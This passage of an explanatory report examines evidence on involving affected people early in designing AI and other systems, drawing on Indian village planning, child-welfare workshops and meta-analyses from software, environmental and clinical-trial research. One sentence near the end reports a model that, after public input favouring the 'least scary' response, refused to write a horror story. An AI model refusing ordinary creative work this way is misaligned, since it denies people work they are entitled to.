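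Commons Connect, a tool used in rural India, comes closer to starting with the problem. It helps villages propose the wells, farm ponds and other shared works they need, which India's rural employment scheme pays for. Ganapathy, Heeks and Iazzolino (2026) studied this process in *Materialising Equity in Community-Centric AI Tools*. Software analyses satellite and environmental data to map water, crops and changes in rainfall. Local people known as landscape stewards then visit each settlement and add details that satellites can't capture, such as who owns a well, whether it needs repair and which castes use it. One steward gave the example of a place where the most disadvantaged castes and tribes had two wells and another caste group had ten.

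Before deciding what app to make, the staff behind the tool asked why the scheme's money was spread so unevenly between villages. Residents in both Amsterdam projects got involved at a later stage than this. But according to the interviews, staff framed the problem, and it is unclear how much the villagers contributed.

Villagers have some power over the tool's output. A steward estimated that the maps differ from reality by 10 to 20 percent, and said that when they differ, "we take the suggestion of the villager". The visits also reach people who live a few kilometres from the village centre and seldom come to meetings, which powerful families tend to dominate. But villagers may need help to check the final report that goes to the local council, because in November 2025 it was available only in English.

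The evidence comes from interviews, group discussions and field visits involving 58 people, 33 of whom were staff or stewards. The tool's developers put the researchers in touch with the local organisations, which arranged the visits. Ganapathy and colleagues acknowledge that they heard too little from the most marginalised villagers and that their findings are not conclusive evidence of greater equity. Greater equity depends on whether poorer households get more of the wells and ponds. The study describes how villages draw up their requests but does not report how many the authorities approved or who benefited.

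### Families who questioned prediction itself

Many child welfare agencies in the United States use models that predict the risk of abuse or neglect, mostly to help decide which families to investigate. Earlier researchers had worked with an agency and asked people about particular design choices. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) worked independently of any agency and asked whether anyone should use these models at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents with direct experience of the system.

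Nineteen of the 32 people who answered a survey disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Many thought the data revealed more about the agencies than about the families. One participant, who ran a private agency and had been in foster care, argued that six open cases on a family's record meant the system had failed to help six times.

The participants suggested using the data to evaluate agencies, or building a tool to advise people who must report suspected abuse, such as teachers, on when not to report. Some wanted to give money directly to families instead of building new technology. A caseworker pointed out that a mother on welfare in California might get $300 to $400 a month, while the lowest payment she had seen for a foster parent was $1,000. A few participants thought prediction could help reduce individual caseworkers' bias while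 larger reforms were under way.

The workshops show that people come up with different ideas when they are free to reject the technology, but not how common these views are. Stapleton and colleagues recruited about a third of the participants through an organisation for affected parents, and they spoke to few former foster children and nobody under 18. The people the agencies exist to protect were therefore mostly absent, and some of them might have put more weight on catching abuse early.

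No agency had promised to act on the results. One participant suspected that the researchers were working for the models' inventors and wanted to learn the objections in advance to overcome them. Opponents had more effect in a case Stapleton and colleagues mention from St. Paul, Minnesota, where parents and teachers organised against an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system, and blocked it. They changed the decision to build the system by campaigning against it rather than by helping to design it.

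### What a fair comparison would need

Neither these projects nor the Pittsburgh food project compared a system built with early involvement to a similar one built without it. Anthropic's experiment with two sets of principles did not test whether the timing of involvement matters.

Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Deciding together on AI in the city with a new handbook* presents fifty methods for involving residents, based on four years of research, and urges cities to involve them from the start. Most of the projects described here give some support to the claim that involvement can change a design. It is much less certain that involvement changes people's lives, because only Smart Check's evaluators counted what happened to the people affected. They found that the redesigned model was still unfair.

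The effect of early involvement could be tested properly with a tool that many villages will use, such as Commons Connect, whereas a city that builds one welfare model has nothing to compare it with. The organisations behind Commons Connect could randomly split the next 40 villages into two equal groups. In one group, stewards would hold meetings in every settlement before anyone drafted a plan. In the other, villagers would comment on a plan that staff had already drafted from the same maps. Two years later, researchers could count the wells and ponds that the authorities had paid for in each group and ask which households were using them.

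## What does evidence from other fields show about involving people?

Few AI projects have involved people early, and hardly any of those have measured the results. Researchers have studied involvement for much longer in office software, environmental planning and clinical trials. Each of these fields has enough cases to compare projects that involved people with projects that involved them less or not at all. These comparisons test only the instrumental argument, that involvement leads to better results.

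### Software and the people who use it

Since the late 1970s, many software developers have believed that a system is more likely to succeed if its future users help to develop it. Jun He and William King (2008) tested this in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, a meta-analysis that combined the results of 82 studies. They sorted the outcomes into two groups: attitudes and behaviour (such as whether users like the system and use it) and productivity (such as the quality of the system and the performance of the organisation).

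Participation was "minimally-to-moderately beneficial", and it affected attitudes and behaviour more than productivity. He and King suggest that the effect on attitudes may largely reflect how strongly academics and consultants had promoted participation. Compared with participation in management more generally, participation in software projects had similar effects on attitudes but improved productivity less.

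Other meta-analyses reached similar conclusions. *The effect of user engagement on system success* (Hwang and Thorn, 1999) combined 25 studies and found moderate positive correlations between participation and several measures, including system quality and use. An analysis of 226 studies covering 42,330 projects concluded that participation alone does not ensure a good outcome.

*A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success* (Bano and Zowghi, 2014) covers 87 studies published between 1980 and 2012 and counts their results instead of averaging them. The abstract lists 52 studies as positive, 12 as negative and 23 as uncertain, while the main text gives 59, 7 and 21. Most studies were positive by either set of figures, but counting gives a tiny benefit the same weight as a large one.

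Researchers in the review most often judged success by users' satisfaction, which they reported as a benefit in 23 studies. They reported lower costs in only two. Satisfaction is a weak measure of performance, because staff may like a payroll program that makes as many mistakes as the old one.

More than half of the 87 studies were surveys, and Bano and Zowghi think the choice of method affected the results. But their figures give little sign that surveys were more favourable. By the main text's count, 31 of the 46 surveys (67 percent) and 28 of the 41 other studies (68 percent) had positive results. A parallel review by Abelein and Paech (2013), *Understanding the Influence of User Participation and Involvement on System Success*, also found that most published correlations were positive.

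### Environmental decisions

Most people affected by a public authority's decision about where to build a road or how to protect a wetland are more like benefit claimants whom a welfare office scores by algorithm than like users of a product. Newig (2019), a researcher at Leuphana University in Germany, presented an analysis of 307 published case studies of such decisions. The research team converted each written account into numbers to compare the cases statistically.

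In 2023 the team published a regression analysis of 305 cases from 22 Western democracies. Their measure of success was how well the resulting plan, agreement or permit protected the environment. Three features of participation predicted stronger protection:

- how intensively participants and organisers communicated
- how far participants could shape the decision
- how well the process represented the different groups with a stake in it

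Participants' power over the decision was the most consistent predictor of stronger rules. Intensive communication was associated with stronger rules on conservation, but not on environmental health.

The participants' own views on the environment also made a large difference, as one would expect if they had real influence, since people use influence to get what they want. Boston's families used theirs to keep school hours that left a racial gap in place. Measured only by that gap, their involvement would have looked harmful.

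*Pathways to implementation*, which used the same collection of 307 cases, also examined whether authorities carried out their decisions. It again found that participation generally had a positive effect on the plans, particularly where people communicated intensively and had power to decide. It identified agreement between stakeholders' perspectives as one of the factors linking participation to results.

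Average effects can hide whose advice the authorities took. In *Evaluating the impact of public participation framing on decision outcomes*, Maxam and Peti (2026) studied environmental assessments of government plans and programmes. How likely a comment was to change a decision depended on how people framed it and on the power, legitimacy and urgency of the group behind it. Maxam and Peti warn that input does not always change decisions, particularly when it comes from marginalised communities.

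### Patients and clinical trials

Medical researchers have produced the most rigorous evidence, because they can sometimes assign involvement at random. *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention* (Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 26 studies of whether involvement helps clinical trials recruit and keep participants. Recruitment is a serious problem for trials, and in one large British funding programme only 56 percent reached their original target.

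The main analysis combined seven randomised studies. In these, patients or other members of the public had helped to design or deliver the information that potential participants received. Involvement multiplied the odds of enrolling by 1.16, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.34. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients would normally enrol. The odds are 100 to 900, or 0.111. With involvement, they become

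0.111 × 1.16 ≈ 0.129

Converting these odds back into a share of patients gives

0.129 ÷ (1 + 0.129) ≈ 0.114

About 114 patients would now enrol, or 14 more than before. The confidence interval runs from one extra patient to 30.

When Crocker and colleagues added 12 studies without random assignment, the odds ratio rose to 1.87, which would mean about 72 extra patients. They rated all 12 at serious or critical risk of bias. But these studies tested more ambitious kinds of involvement than rewriting a leaflet, so part of the larger effect may be real.

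Involving community organisations did not always help recruitment. In one American trial of a programme to prevent diabetes, Catholic church partners proposed a way to recruit Mexican Americans and helped carry it out. The odds of enrolling were 13 times as high as with the researchers' own methods. In another trial, churches and other religious organisations were less successful than the health system at recruiting African Americans with diabetes, with an odds ratio of 0.41. The researchers thought people might not want others in their congregation to know about their illness. Neither study was randomised, so the exact figures are unreliable.

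Who took part also seemed to matter. Across all 19 studies, the odds ratio was 3.14 when at least one of the people involved had experience of the illness as a patient or carer, and 1.07 when none did. This counts against using stand-ins, such as the actors who played patients for one health chatbot. But the studies differed in many other ways, and Crocker and colleagues call the finding exploratory.

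The evidence on keeping participants in a trial was too limited to show an effect in either direction. Enrolment is also only one part of a trial's success, since a trial can fill its places quickly and still test a treatment that few patients want.

### Did anyone compare early with late?

The software studies mostly compare more user involvement with less. Bano and Zowghi found no convincing evidence that any one stage is best for involving users, though many authors recommend doing so while the team is still deciding what the system should do.

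None of the three features in the environmental research concerns timing. An authority that ignored residents until the final draft of a plan, then let them rewrite it, would still score highly on power.

Crocker and colleagues compared involvement that began with different tasks: planning how to recruit, writing information for patients, and approaching people directly. They found no significant difference. But all three tasks come after researchers have chosen the trial's question and treatment. None of the 26 studies tested the effect of involving patients earlier, in choosing the question or designing the trial. Crocker and colleagues think, plausibly, that this might have a larger effect, because patients could then change more than the information they are given.

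The other fields give better evidence about how much power participants should have than about when they should join. The case for starting early therefore still depends mainly on Collingridge's reasoning that changes become more expensive as a project goes on.

### Why good results can mislead

Organisations that choose to involve people differ from those that don't. Suppose 100 authorities each write an environmental plan. Fifty of them care a lot about the environment, and 80 percent of these write a strong plan whether or not they consult anyone. Only 40 percent of the other 50 do. If 40 of the committed authorities involve the public, but only 10 of the others, the results are:

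| | Authorities | Strong plans | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involved the public | 50 | 32 + 4 = 36 | 72% |
| Did not | 50 | 8 + 16 = 24 | 48% |

Involvement appears to add 24 percentage points, although in this example it has no effect at all.

The environmental team's 2023 regression partly addressed this problem by controlling for the authority's goals, and the effects of participation remained. But the team had to judge those goals from published accounts of each case, and a regression can't adjust for differences that nobody recorded. The finding about power is the best available, but it is less secure than a reader might expect from 305 cases.

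The same problem could easily affect evidence about AI. A company that talks to the public before it designs anything may also have more money, more patient managers and better engineers, so its systems might have turned out well anyway.

Failed projects are also less likely to appear in the evidence. The environmental researchers could use only cases that had been written up, and few people write about a consultation that ended without a result. If small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished, the published ones will look unusually successful. Crocker and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it, but a test on seven randomised studies could easily miss it. In AI, a project that residents stop at the first meeting may never be named or evaluated.

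Satisfaction surveys can make a participatory project look more successful than it was, because the people who run it usually want it to succeed and participants who have given up their evenings may want to believe it was worthwhile. The environmental team avoided some of this bias by examining what plans contained, although a strict plan does not guarantee a cleaner river. Enrolment in a trial is harder to exaggerate because researchers can count it.

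### A study that would avoid these problems

A fair test needs many similar projects. Suppose 60 cities are considering AI for their welfare offices and agree to let researchers decide at random when residents join. The researchers pair cities of similar size and budget, then toss a coin within each pair.

In the early group, benefit claimants meet before the city has decided on a purpose. They can propose software that looks for fraud, software that finds people who are missing out on payments, or no software at all. In the late group, claimants meet once the city has a prototype. Both groups get the same number of sessions, the same pay and equally skilled facilitators, so that timing is the only planned difference.

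The researchers could also test the effect of giving claimants power in the same study. Half the cities in each group would promise to follow the claimants' decision unless the elected council overruled it in public, and the other half would only have to listen. This would create four groups of 15, but all 60 cities would still count towards both questions. The researchers would compare the 30 cities that start early with the 30 that start late, and the 30 that give claimants power with the 30 that do not. Amsterdam's experience and the environmental research both suggest that power may matter at least as much as timing.

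Before the draw, the researchers would publish what they planned to measure. Good measures would be the share of people entitled to benefits who receive them, the number of applicants investigated despite doing nothing wrong, and the time to a first payment. Researchers can measure all of these even in a city that drops its AI project, so abandoned projects would stay in the results. An independent team would take the measurements without knowing which group each city was in. Claimants from cities outside the study should help choose the measures. Otherwise, officials could define success as money saved, and count it as a failure if claimants persuaded a city to look for unpaid benefits.

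Even 60 cities would detect only a fairly large effect. Suppose the share of entitled people who receive benefits typically varies between cities by about 10 percentage points (the standard deviation). By a common rule of thumb, a comparison of 30 cities with 30 others has a good chance of detecting a difference of

10 × √(16 ÷ 30) ≈ 7.3 percentage points

The researchers would need about 178 cities in each group to detect a difference of 3 points, or somewhat fewer with pairing. A study of this size would probably miss an effect as small as the one on trial enrolment, which was 1.4 points in the example above.

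Only cities willing to accept either result of the coin toss would join, so the findings might not apply to reluctant ones. The comparison would still be fair, because both groups would consist of willing cities. Medical researchers already run experiments inside larger projects in this way. In *The impact of advertising patient and public involvement on trial recruitment*, Hughes-Morley, Hann and colleagues (2016) embedded a randomised test of recruitment in an existing trial, and assigned clusters instead of individual patients.

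### What carries over to AI?

The software findings should apply best to AI tools for employees. A caseworker who helps design a screening program will probably like it more and use it more, but the program may not make better decisions. These studies provide much less evidence about the people caseworkers screen. Bano and Zowghi left the word "stakeholder" out of their search because many stakeholders never use the software.

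The environmental cases do cover people who are affected but aren't users, so they are a better guide to public-sector AI. They give cities a reason to go beyond holding more meetings and let residents make some decisions. The medical findings apply most directly when an AI project needs volunteers, for example to record their speech or share their health records. A team could ask community members to help write the invitation, then test it against the team's own version.

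Other results may not transfer because AI systems work differently from older software. Much of the software research dates from a time when programs mainly followed rules that programmers had written. If a payroll clerk asked for overtime on a separate line, a programmer could add exactly that. A developer can't always build a request into a trained model so precisely. For example, when members of the public asked Anthropic for the "least scary" response, the resulting model refused to write a horror story.

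Retraining can also undo a change that people asked for. Suppose claimants persuade a city to correct a model that wrongly flags single parents. A year later, the supplier retrains the model on new records, and the fault returns. Researchers who measured results only at launch would report a success. They would need to measure again after each major update, and claimants would need a way to reopen the discussion.

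Another difficulty is that AI models are reused in new places. A wetland plan applies to one wetland, but a supplier can sell the same model to 50 cities after consulting residents in only one of them. The benefits of that consultation may not carry over to the other cities. In the two diabetes trials, recruiting through churches worked very well in one community and badly in another. A city that buys the model would have to consult its own residents, but by then the model's purpose and most of its design would already be fixed.
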